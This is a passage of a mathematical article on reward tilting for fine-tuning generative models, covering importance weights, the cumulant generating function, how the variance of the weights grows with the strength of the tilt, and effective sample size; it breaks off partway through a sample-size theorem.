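# Importance weights and control variates in training toward a reward, and how their variance grows with the strength of the tilt

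## Reward tilts and importance weights

A generative model is a program that draws random samples, such as images, molecules or passages of text, from a probability distribution learned from data. Developers often want to shift that distribution after training, for example toward images that people find attractive or solutions that pass a test. A reward function r assigns each sample x a number, with higher numbers for better samples. A reward tilt multiplies the probability of every sample by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The operation is much older than machine learning. Statisticians call it exponential tilting, actuaries call it the Esscher transform, and physicists know it from the Boltzmann distribution. AI developers use it mainly to fine-tune language models and image generators to match human preferences or pass automatic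 checks of correctness.

Call the trained model the base model, and write p(x) for the probability it gives to a sample x. The tilted distribution with strength λ is

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big],$$

where the normaliser Z is the average of the exponential factor over base samples. At λ = 0 the tilt is the base model itself. For positive λ, a sample whose reward is one unit higher than another's gains a factor of e^λ in relative odds. The tilt only redistributes probability: a sample that the base model could never produce still has probability zero afterwards. For a model that answers prompts, all of this holds prompt by prompt, and each prompt has its own Z.

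### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential is the solution to a particular compromise. A developer who maximised expected reward and nothing else would end up with a model that emits its single best-scoring output forever. That output might not even be good, since a reward function learned from human judgments is accurate only near the kind of samples those judgments covered. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons, accuracy and diversity, for the usual remedy, which is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q it is the average, over samples from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)); it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is then

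$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Most papers write β for 1/λ and call it the KL penalty coefficient. A large λ means a cheap penalty and a strong tilt.

The maximiser follows in a few lines, and the argument needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives what may be the shortest version. Take the definition of the tilted distribution, and compare q with it instead of with p:

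$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p_\lambda(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - \lambda r(x) + \log Z.$$

Averaging both sides over q turns the left side into KL(q‖p_λ) and the first term on the right into KL(q‖p). Rearranging and dividing by λ gives

$$J(q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q is the tilted distribution p_λ. So p_λ is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is (1/λ) log Z. The argument requires Z to be finite, which it always is if the reward has an upper bound.

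*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives uniqueness instead from the strict concavity of the objective. It also notes that training on human preferences and training on verifiable answers share this objective and differ only in the source of r. The last equation also shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to p_λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) builds on that equivalence and interprets the tilt as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and e^{λr} as the evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore already targets p_λ, even without importance weights. However, the maximum is taken over all distributions, and a real network can represent only some of them, so training can at best get close to p_λ.

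### Averages under a distribution that is hard to sample

The formula for p_λ does not provide a practical way to draw samples. To sample from the tilt, a language model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time would have to multiply the probability of each candidate token by the average of e^{λr} over every possible continuation, but the reward is available only when the text is finished. Computing Z by summing over every passage is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 passages of length 100. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

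Rejection sampling gives exact samples from p_λ if the reward has a known maximum r_max. It draws each x from the base model and keeps it with probability e^{λ(r(x) − r_max)}. The fraction kept is Z e^{−λ r_max}, which at a strong tilt approaches the base model's probability of reaching the maximum reward. For a hard problem, that probability may be one in a million.

Importance sampling keeps every draw and attaches a number to it. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, put the contrast neatly: rejection amounts to giving each sample a random weight of 0 or 1, while importance sampling gives it a fixed one, which removes a source of noise. The importance weight of a sample here is w(x) = e^{λr(x)}. For any quantity f(x), the definition of p_λ gives

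$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[f(x)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x) f(x)]}{Z} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x) f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)]}.$$

The left side is an average over samples nobody has. The right side involves only base samples, which the model can produce at will. Replacing the exact averages by averages over n base samples x_1, …, x_n with weights w_1, …, w_n leads to two estimators, depending on whether Z is available:

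$$\hat f_Z = \frac{1}{nZ}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f(x_i), \qquad \hat f_{SN} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

The second is the self-normalised estimator. It divides the weights by their own sum, so Z cancels and nobody has to know it.

An estimator is random because it depends on which samples are drawn. Its bias is the gap between its average over many repetitions of the sampling and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of a single result from that average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The estimator with known Z is unbiased at every n. The self-normalised estimator is generally biased because it is a ratio of two noisy sums, but the bias typically becomes negligible as n grows, as Owen (2025) recalls in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*. The self-normalised estimator has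 the advantage of being exact when f is a constant, whereas the estimator with known Z returns the constant times a noisy factor.

There is some evidence that self-normalising is the right default. Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, proved that no other way of estimating a bounded one-dimensional tilted distribution from base samples has a better worst case in the limit of many samples. This result gives little information about how large the worst-case error is. The constants in their error bounds grow exponentially with the tilt, a problem they leave open.

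Much of the literature on importance sampling, including the work of Owen and of Llorente and Martino, is about choosing a good distribution to sample from. Fine-tuning leaves less choice, because the samples come from the base model. The reward and λ then determine how far those samples are from the ones the developer wants.

### Four samples

Suppose the base model produces four samples with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their weights, and each weight's share of the total, are as follows.

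| Reward | Weight at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 2 | Share at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 7.39 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 54.60 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | 403.43 | 0.865 |

The unweighted mean reward is 1.5. The self-normalised estimate of the mean reward under the tilt is 2.49 at λ = 1 and 2.84 at λ = 2. Doubling λ squares every weight, so the ratio of the best sample's weight to the worst's rises from 20 to 403. The top sample has nearly two thirds of the total weight at λ = 1 and 86 per cent at λ = 2, where the other three samples contribute little even though each took as much work to generate and score. If the top sample is unusual in some way unrelated to the reward, the estimate will reflect that. A strong tilt therefore makes training noisy, and the noise can grow very fast with λ.

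The estimate is a weighted average of these four rewards, so it also cannot exceed the largest of them, 3, however large λ becomes. This is true even if the base model occasionally produces a reward of 5 that is not in this batch.

### The function K(λ)

Most of what one wants to know about a tilt is contained in a single function, K(λ) = log Z, with Z regarded as a function of λ. Its name is the cumulant generating function of the reward under the base model. At λ = 0 every weight is 1, so K(0) = 0. Differentiating once gives

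$$K'(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[r(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[r(x)],$$

which is the mean reward under the tilt. Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives

$$K''(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[r(x)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[r(x)]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{p_\lambda}(r(x)),$$

the variance of the reward under the tilt. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected reward never falls as λ rises, and it rises fastest where the tilted model's rewards are most spread out. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove these identities for bounded rewards, along with a more general one: for any bounded function f of the reward, the rate at which its tilted mean changes with λ is the covariance of f and the reward under the tilt. The same calculation works for any bounded quantity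 that depends on the sample. What a small extra tilt does to such a quantity therefore depends only on how it varies together with the reward.

The KL divergence comes from K as well. The log ratio of tilted to base probability is λr(x) − K(λ), and its average under the tilt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) = \lambda K'(\lambda) - K(\lambda).$$

For a concrete case, let the four rewards above be the whole base distribution, each with probability one quarter.

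| λ | K(λ) | Mean reward K′(λ) | Variance K″(λ) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.49 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4.76 | 2.84 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

We can check the derivation using the row for λ = 1, where the tilt's penalised reward is 2.49 − 0.44 = 2.05, which equals K(1) as expected. This is higher than the score from leaving the base model unchanged, which is 1.5, and the score from putting all the probability on the best sample, which is 3 − log 4, or about 1.61.

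The second unit of λ raises the mean reward by 0.35, compared with 0.99 for the first. Rewards with a maximum behave like this in general, because the tilted distribution eventually concentrates near the maximum and the reward's variance, K″, shrinks. For a reward that depends on one direction of a Gaussian input, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that K″ eventually falls in proportion to 1/λ². A reward that is normally distributed under the base model, with mean μ and variance σ², has no maximum. In that case K(λ) = λμ + λ²σ²/2, so the variance stays at σ² for every λ and the mean reward rises by σ² with each unit of λ.

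If a model is at tilt a, a further tilt of size h multiplies its probabilities by e^{hr(x)} and renormalises them. The result is exactly p_{a+h}, because the exponents add. The log of the normaliser for that step is K(a + h) − K(a). A developer can therefore reach the same distribution, p_λ, in one step or in many smaller ones.

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution, because it multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, e^{λc}, which cancels. K increases by λc and K′ by c, while K″ and the KL divergence don't change. Rewards of 100, 101, 102 and 103 would give the same shares as in the first table. Programmers use this to avoid numerical overflow, by subtracting the largest reward in the batch before taking exponentials. The constant can also differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards whose difference depends only on the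 prompt have the same optimal model. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is known.

### How the models learn from noised samples

Weighted training applies most directly to models that learn by regression. One example is a flow model, which turns noise into data by moving points along paths. To train one, a program takes a data sample x and a vector z of Gaussian noise, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two; in the simplest version the mixture is x_t = (1 − t)z + tx. The network receives x_t and t, and its target is the velocity of the path, x − z. It cannot match this target exactly, because many different pairs of noise and data pass through the same point. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average velocity over those pairs, the conditional mean E[x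 − z | x_t]. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) describes this regression as the basis of large generators of images, video and proteins. To generate a sample, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps. Diffusion models are closely related. They can learn the conditional mean of the clean sample given the noisy one, and the network that computes it is called a denoiser. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the reward is linear in x, or falls off with squared distance from some reference point, feeding shifted inputs to the existing denoiser yields the tilt without weights or retraining. For most other rewards, the tilted denoiser is a ratio of two conditional averages that nobody can compute exactly.

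A masked diffusion language model applies the same idea to text, with deletion as the noise. In the simplest version, the program picks a time t, replaces each token of a training text with a mask symbol with probability 1 − t, and passes the damaged text to the network. For every hidden position, the network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true token, summed over the hidden positions and multiplied by a factor that depends on t. It is smallest when the outputs match the true probabilities of the hidden tokens given the visible ones. Generation starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in a few positions per step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discrete Tilt Matching* that the same finished text can arise through exponentially many orders of unmasking. Computing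 its total probability p(x) is therefore infeasible, and reinforcement learning methods that need log p(x) must approximate it. The importance weight e^{λr(x)} avoids this problem because it requires only the finished text and its reward.

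## How the variance of the weights grows with the tilt

Chen and colleagues consider reweighting base samples to the full tilt and then fine-tuning on them usually unworkable, because the weights have high variance and the model collapses onto a few kinds of output. That variance depends only on λ and how rewards are distributed under the base model, and it can be computed exactly from the function K.

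### The exact law

The mean weight under the base model is Z = e^{K(λ)}. Squaring a weight doubles its exponent, so the mean squared weight is E_p[e^{2λr}] = e^{K(2λ)}. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance. The raw number means little, since adding a constant to every reward rescales all the weights, so it is better to divide by the squared mean:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(w)}{(\mathbb{E}_p[w])^2} = e^{K(2\lambda) - 2K(\lambda)} - 1.$$

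This is the relative variance of the weights. Its square root, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of tilted distributions*, Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025) use the exponential alone, which is the mean squared weight divided by the squared mean weight. If M(λ) denotes this second-moment ratio, the relative variance is M(λ) − 1.

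For the four equally likely rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the previous section, K(1) = 2.05 and K(2) = 4.76, so M(1) = e^{0.65}, or about 1.92. The relative variance is 0.92 at λ = 1 and 2.05 at λ = 2.

The same quantity measures how far the tilted distribution is from the base. A weight divided by Z is the probability ratio p_λ(x)/p(x), whose mean under the base model is 1, so the relative variance equals

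$$\chi^2(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\left(\frac{p_\lambda(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence. Nielsen and Nock (2013), in *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences*, prove the formula in terms of K for any two members of an exponential family, meaning a set of distributions that are all tilts of one another. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, connects it to sampling error in the simplest possible case. If Z is known, the average of n normalised weights is an estimate of the number 1, and its mean squared error is exactly the chi-squared divergence divided by n.

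For a weak tilt, expanding K in powers of λ gives

$$K(2\lambda) - 2K(\lambda) = \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(r) + \lambda^3 \kappa_3 + \dots,$$

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean. It is positive when the rewards have a long upper tail. The relative variance therefore starts out as about λ² times the reward variance, and doubling a weak tilt roughly quadruples it. This quadratic start is one reason to divide a tilt, as *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) does by replacing one tilt of e^{λr} with N tilts of e^{λr/N}.

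For stronger tilts it helps to differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log M(\lambda) = 2\big[K'(2\lambda) - K'(\lambda)\big].$$

Since K′ is the mean reward under the tilt, the bracket is the increase in mean reward from doubling λ. It is never negative, so the relative variance never falls as the tilt gets stronger. The variance grows fast while doubling λ would still raise the mean reward a lot, and nearly stops growing once doubling λ would add little.

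There is also an exact relation to the KL divergence. Substituting the formulas for K shows that

$$\log M(\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_{2\lambda}).$$

Both terms are non-negative, which gives the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) that Sanz-Alonso uses. For weak tilts the two terms are nearly equal, so the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, an approximation that Nielsen and Nock also derive. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence from the base model sees the first term but misses the second, which can be much larger.

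### Three reward distributions

For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the relative variance is e^{λ²σ²} − 1, which follows from the quadratic K given earlier. The tilted rewards are still normally distributed with standard deviation σ, but their mean is λσ standard deviations higher.

| λσ | Relative variance of the weights | Standard deviation divided by mean | KL divergence (nats) |
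|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 7.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8,102 | 90 | 4.5 |

Raising the mean reward by one standard deviation adds little variance to the weights, but raising it by three makes the weights' standard deviation 90 times their mean.

Simulation can easily underestimate these numbers. The mean weight comes mostly from samples about λσ standard deviations above the mean reward, but the mean squared weight comes from samples about 2λσ standard deviations above it. At λσ = 3, the latter are six standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one base sample in a billion reaches. A batch of ordinary size will contain no such sample, so the variance measured in it will be far too small. Sanz-Alonso published sample-size bounds for shifted normal distributions, based on simulations with 10⁸ draws. For a shift of two standard deviations,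 the published figure implies a chi-squared divergence of about 56, close to the exact 53.6. For a shift of 3.5, it implies about 12,000, whereas the formula gives e^{12.25} − 1, or about 209,000. The simulated figure is probably too low because the draws that contribute most lie around seven standard deviations out, and even 10⁸ draws will almost never include one.

**Pass-or-fail rewards.** Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base model succeeds with probability s. Then

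$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1 - s + s\,e^{2\lambda}}{(1 - s + s\,e^{\lambda})^2}.$$

As λ grows, the terms with e^{2λ} dominate and M tends to 1/s, so the relative variance levels off at (1 − s)/s. By then the failures have negligible weight and all the successes have the same weight, so a stronger tilt hardly changes the variance. The next table compares this reward at s = 0.1 with a normal reward that has the same standard deviation, 0.3.

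| λ | M(λ), pass-or-fail reward | M(λ), normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8,103 |

At small tilts, the pass-or-fail reward is worse than the normal one, because its rare successes give it a long upper tail and a positive κ₃. As the tilt grows, the pass-or-fail case approaches its ceiling of 10, while the normal case grows without limit.

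The ceiling can still be high. It is a million if the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. M reaches about a quarter of that when λ = log(1/s), which is 13.8 in this example, and the tilted model then succeeds about half the time. For any reward with a maximum, each squared weight is at most the weight times the largest possible weight, so M(λ) is at most e^{λr_max}/Z. That bound is the reciprocal of the fraction of samples that rejection sampling would keep.

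Some rewards have a maximum that the base model approaches but never reaches. For these rewards M(λ) grows without bound, but Iyer and colleagues prove that the growth is only polynomial under a mild condition: if the probability of a reward within t of the maximum shrinks like t^α as t goes to zero, then M(λ) grows like λ^α. A reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 has α = 1, and M(λ) is close to λ/2 for a strong tilt, so λ = 10 gives about 5. The exponent α is larger when samples near the maximum are scarcer. A Beta(2, 5) distribution, which Iyer and colleagues use in their experiments, has α = 5.

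**Exponentially distributed rewards.** Now suppose the probability of a reward above t is e^{−t}. Here K(λ) = −log(1 − λ), which is finite for every λ below 1, and the tilted reward is again exponentially distributed, with mean 1/(1 − λ). The relative variance of the weights works out to

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{1 - 2\lambda} \qquad \text{for } \lambda < \tfrac12.$$

The variance of the weights is 0.125 at λ = 0.25, 0.8 at λ = 0.4 and 12 at λ = 0.49. It is infinite from λ = 0.5 onwards because K(2λ) no longer exists, even though the tilted distribution is well defined up to λ = 1. Iyer and colleagues use this example to show that the second-moment ratio cannot describe the accuracy of reweighting for strong tilts of such rewards.

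This happens at a modest tilt. At λ = 0.5 the mean reward has only doubled, from 1 to 2, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.31 nats. The normal reward at λσ = 1 has a larger KL divergence, 0.5 nats, but a relative variance of only 1.72. The KL divergence alone is therefore a poor guide to the variance of the weights. The two do agree in some problems. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study the estimation of rare-event probabilities as the noise shrinks, and get the same growth rates for the sample size from the KL divergence and from the coefficient of variation.

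The threshold is the same if x is a standard normal variable and the reward is x²/2. The tilt then raises the variance of x from 1 to 1/(1 − λ). Sanz-Alonso notes that the chi-squared divergence from a standard normal becomes infinite once the target's variance reaches 2, which happens at λ = 0.5. In both cases the self-normalised estimator still converges to the right answer for bounded functions, but its error is no longer guaranteed to shrink at the usual 1/√n rate.

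Iyer and colleagues show that log M grows like λ^{b/(b−1)} when the reward is linear in x and the base density falls off like e^{−c|x|^b} with b > 1. Setting b = 2 gives the λ² of the normal case. A larger b makes the tail thinner and brings the power closer to 1. As b falls towards 1, the exponential case, the power goes to infinity.

Unbounded reward distributions are still useful models even though every real scoring program returns bounded rewards. M(λ) depends on K at 2λ, and a distant maximum has little effect on K until the tilt is strong enough to bring samples near it. If rewards look normal up to a cutoff four standard deviations above the mean, M follows the normal formula closely while 2λσ is well below four. The cutoff begins to slow M's growth only as 2λσ approaches four. For the tilts that a developer can use in practice, the shape of the upper tail may matter more than whether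 a maximum exists.

### Rewards that add up many parts

Suppose the reward is a sum of d parts that are independent and identically distributed under the base model, such as the scores on d unrelated questions. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so K(λ) is d times the function for one part. The exponent K(2λ) − 2K(λ) is therefore also d times its value for one part, so M is the single-part ratio raised to the power d.

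A single pass-or-fail part with a success rate of 0.1 has an M of only 1.19 at λ = 1. Ten such parts together have an M of about 5.9, and a hundred have an M of about 48 million. Treating the sum of a hundred parts as normal, with variance 100 × 0.09 = 9, gives e⁹, or about 8,100, which is far too low. The normal approximation is good near the middle of the distribution but poor in the far tail, where the large weights are.

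This is the usual explanation of why importance sampling fails in high dimensions. Coste and Goldman (2026), in *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling*, likewise point out that the KL divergence between target and base can grow in proportion to the dimension. However, d here counts the independent parts that the reward adds up, which need not be related to the number of coordinates in a sample. An image may have a million pixels, but if the reward depends only on its average brightness, the weights vary exactly as they would if each sample were just that one number. Sanz-Alonso points out more generally that the curse of dimension comes entirely from the tendency of distributions to move apart as the dimension grows, which doesn't happen in many applied problems. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, therefore analyse the computation needed using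 an "intrinsic dimension" in place of the number of coordinates. One of their definitions agrees with what statisticians call the effective number of parameters.

The variance of the weights also depends on how the total reward is scaled. If a developer averages the d scores instead of adding them, each part receives a tilt of only λ/d. For large d, the exponent is then about λ² times the variance of one part, divided by d, so the variance of the weights shrinks as parts are added, but the tilt also becomes weaker. If the scores are added and tend to rise and fall together, the variance of the weights is larger than the calculation for independent parts suggests. For d identical copies of one normal score, the exponent is multiplied by d² instead of d.

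### From weights to weighted averages

Nobody trains on the weights themselves. What matters is the error in a weighted average of some function f, and this brings in a second effect of the tilt. Let f̄ be the true mean of f under p_λ. The error of the self-normalised estimator is

$$\hat f_{SN} - \bar f = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f(x_i) - \bar f)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Each term in the numerator has mean zero under the base model, and for large n the denominator is close to nZ. The variance is therefore approximately

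$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f_{SN}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2 (f - \bar f)^2]}{Z^2} = \frac{M(\lambda)}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_{2\lambda}}\big[(f(x) - \bar f)^2\big].$$

The last step uses the fact that weighting base samples by w² is the same as tilting by 2λ. So the error depends on how far f is from its mean under the target p_λ when samples are drawn from p_{2λ}.

How much the reweighting costs depends on f:

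- If f is unrelated to the reward, its distribution is the same at every tilt, and the variance is M(λ) times what n true samples from p_λ would give.
- If f is the reward itself and is normally distributed, the variance is larger by a further factor of 1 + λ²σ², because the mean reward at 2λ is well above the mean at λ. At λσ = 2 the total factor is 273, compared with M = 54.6.
- If f is a pass-or-fail reward with s = 0.1 and λ = 3, the factor is only 2.4, although M is 4.9. Nearly all the mass at 2λ is on successes, and the success rate at λ is already 69 per cent, so f is never far from its mean where the squared weights are large.

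Mandal and colleagues derive the variance for the case where f is 1 inside some region and 0 outside, so that its mean is the probability of the region. If that probability is one half, then (f − f̄)² is 1/4 everywhere, and the variance in this approximation is exactly M(λ)/4n, compared with 1/4n for true samples. Iyer and colleagues prove a related theorem for a continuous one-dimensional variable and a tilt function that increases with it. They compare the estimated probability of falling below each threshold with the true one. The largest gap over all thresholds is typically of order √(M(λ)/n), with constants that depend on neither the distribution nor the tilt.

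### Distance from the whole tilted distribution

A generative model has to reproduce the whole tilted distribution, not only a few averages. Mandal and colleagues therefore bound the Wasserstein distance between the weighted samples and p_λ. The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of sand, and is the average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In a simple case of their theorem, with samples in three or more dimensions, the expected distance is at most

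$$C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_{2\lambda}}\|x\|^2}\;\,C_w \left(n^{-1/d} + \sqrt{M(\lambda)}\,n^{-1/2}\right), \qquad C_w = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{2\lambda r}]\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-2\lambda r}],$$

where d is now the dimension of x and C depends on neither the base distribution nor n. The typical size of a sample enters under the doubled tilt, p_{2λ}. With true samples from p_λ it would enter under p_λ.

Mandal and colleagues argue that one shouldn't expect to remove this doubling in general. Their proof divides space into small regions and adds up the errors in the regions' probabilities. For a single region, the central limit theorem gives the size of the error when n is large, and this size depends on the region's mass under p_{2λ}, as in the variance formula above. The argument is convincing for a single region, but it does not prove that every bound on the Wasserstein distance must contain the doubled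 tilt. When the reward is bounded, their second theorem avoids the doubled tilt in one place by measuring the size of the samples under p_λ, though this introduces another constant, V.

The weakness of these results is their large constants. For normal rewards C_w = e^{4λ²σ²}, which at λσ = 2 is about 8.9 million, whereas M is 54.6. For the pass-or-fail reward with s = 0.1, C_w is about 2,000 at λ = 5 and keeps growing, although M never exceeds 10. Much of the gap comes from one step in the proof, which uses E_p[e^{−2λr}] to bound the mean of the squared reciprocal of the batch's average weight. For large n the average weight is close to Z, and replacing the bound with 1/Z² would turn C_w into M(λ).

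V has a similar problem. In the theorem it is e^{λr_max} E_p[w²]/E_p[w], where r_max bounds the size of the reward, but the proof has E_p[w]/E_p[w²] in place of the last ratio. For s = 0.1 and λ = 3, the two versions are 285 and 1.4. The smaller one follows from the inequality used in the proof, but the proof also has a factor of √C_w that the theorem omits, so exponential growth remains in either case. Mandal and colleagues expect that polynomial constants are possible, which is plausible because M grows polynomially for bounded rewards. In their convergence experiment, the error falls at about the predicted rate as n goes from 100 to 100,000, but they use a single tilt, so the experiment doesn't test the dependence on λ.

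For a restricted class of distributions, Coste and Goldman find the exact order of the distance, and the doubled tilt is absent. They assume that both densities live on a d-dimensional cube, with d at least 3, are smooth, and are bounded above and away from zero. For a large number of samples the expected Wasserstein distance is then proportional to

$$n^{-1/d} \int p_\lambda(x)\,p(x)^{-1/d}\,dx,$$

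up to constants that depend only on d. The integral is large if the tilted distribution puts mass where base samples are sparse, because the sand then has to travel across wide gaps between samples. The noise in the weights is still there, but at a fixed λ it shrinks like n^{−1/2}, faster than the gaps close, so it disappears from the leading term. Unbounded weights are outside the theorem, and Coste and Goldman consider them hard to include.

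This does not make strong tilts safe in high dimensions. With d = 100, a million samples reduce n^{−1/d} only to 0.87, so the gaps hardly close and the Wasserstein distance stays large with or without a tilt. A network trained on the samples has to fill the gaps by generalising. The weighted averages it learns from have errors of order n^{−1/2}, which still depend on the factor M(λ) and the doubled tilt.

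## Effective sample size and the number of samples a tilt needs

A batch of n weighted samples usually carries less information than n samples from the tilt would. The effective sample size (ESS) is the standard measure of how much less:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. For the four samples with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is 2.1 at λ = 1 and 1.3 at λ = 2.

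Dividing both sums by n turns the formula into n times the squared mean weight, divided by the mean squared weight. In a large batch these means are close to their values under the base model, so

$$\mathrm{ESS} \approx \frac{n}{M(\lambda)} = \frac{n}{1 + \chi^2(p_\lambda\,\|\,p)}.$$

If rewards are normally distributed, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size (ESS) of about 368 at λσ = 1 and 18 at λσ = 2. At λσ = 3 the formula gives 0.12, although the ESS computed from actual weights is never below 1.

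The ESS is easily confused with the variance of an estimate and with the number of samples needed to make the estimate reliable. The variance depends on the function f as well as on the weights. The number of samples needed can be far from what one would infer from either the ESS or the variance.

### What the ESS approximates

The ESS is supposed to be the number of samples from p_λ that would estimate an average as precisely as the n weighted ones do. The variance formula from the previous section gives that number for large n:

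$$n_f \approx \frac{n}{M(\lambda)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_\lambda}(f)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{2\lambda}}\big[(f(x) - \bar f)^2\big]}.$$

The ESS keeps the first factor and drops the second, which equals 1 when f is unrelated to the reward.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the approximation to a 1992 technical report by Kong and filled in the missing steps. Kong ignored the bias of the self-normalised estimator, expanded its variance to second order, and dropped a remainder term, which is the covariance, under the tilt, between the weight and the squared deviation of f. Kong and two co-authors later admitted that this term might not be small, but they liked the result because it does not depend on f.

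In the previous section's examples, the ESS is too low for the mean of the pass-or-fail reward and too high for the mean of the normally distributed reward. Elvira and colleagues simulated the normal case by reweighting 4, 16 and 256 samples from a normal distribution to a shifted copy of it. The ESS was too high in every case, and the error grew with the shift.

For some functions f, n weighted samples can estimate the mean more accurately than n samples from the tilted distribution. Let x be standard normal under the base model, with reward −x²/2, and let f(x) = x. At λ = 1 the tilt halves the variance of x. The ESS is 0.87n, but n_f is 1.30n, because the base model produces more of the values of x far from zero that matter for the mean, and the weights reduce their influence. The ESS never exceeds n, so it can't reflect this gain.

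The estimated ESS also cannot reveal an infinite variance, for which the true ESS is zero. Elvira and colleagues consider this a major defect. They also point out a problem with resampling, which draws a new batch from the old one in proportion to the weights and then weights every draw equally. The ESS then returns to n, even if the new batch is a single sample repeated n times. One repair they suggest is to compute the ESS from |f(x)|w(x) instead of w(x), so that it depends on f, the function being averaged.

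### The exponential of the KL divergence

How large must n be before an estimate is any good? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions the answer is roughly e^L, where L is the KL divergence from the base model to the tilt:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) = \lambda K'(\lambda) - K(\lambda).$$

The normalised weight is ρ(x) = w(x)/Z, so log ρ(x) = λr(x) − K(λ). The average of log ρ(x) under the tilt is L, so a typical sample from the tilt is about e^L times as likely under the tilt as under the base model. This suggests that the base model needs about e^L draws to produce samples of that kind.

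Their Theorem 1.1 makes this precise in both directions. If n = e^{L+u} for some u ≥ 0, the estimator with known Z satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat f_Z - \bar f\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[f^2]}\,\left(e^{-u/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\lambda(\log\rho > L + u/2)}\right),$$

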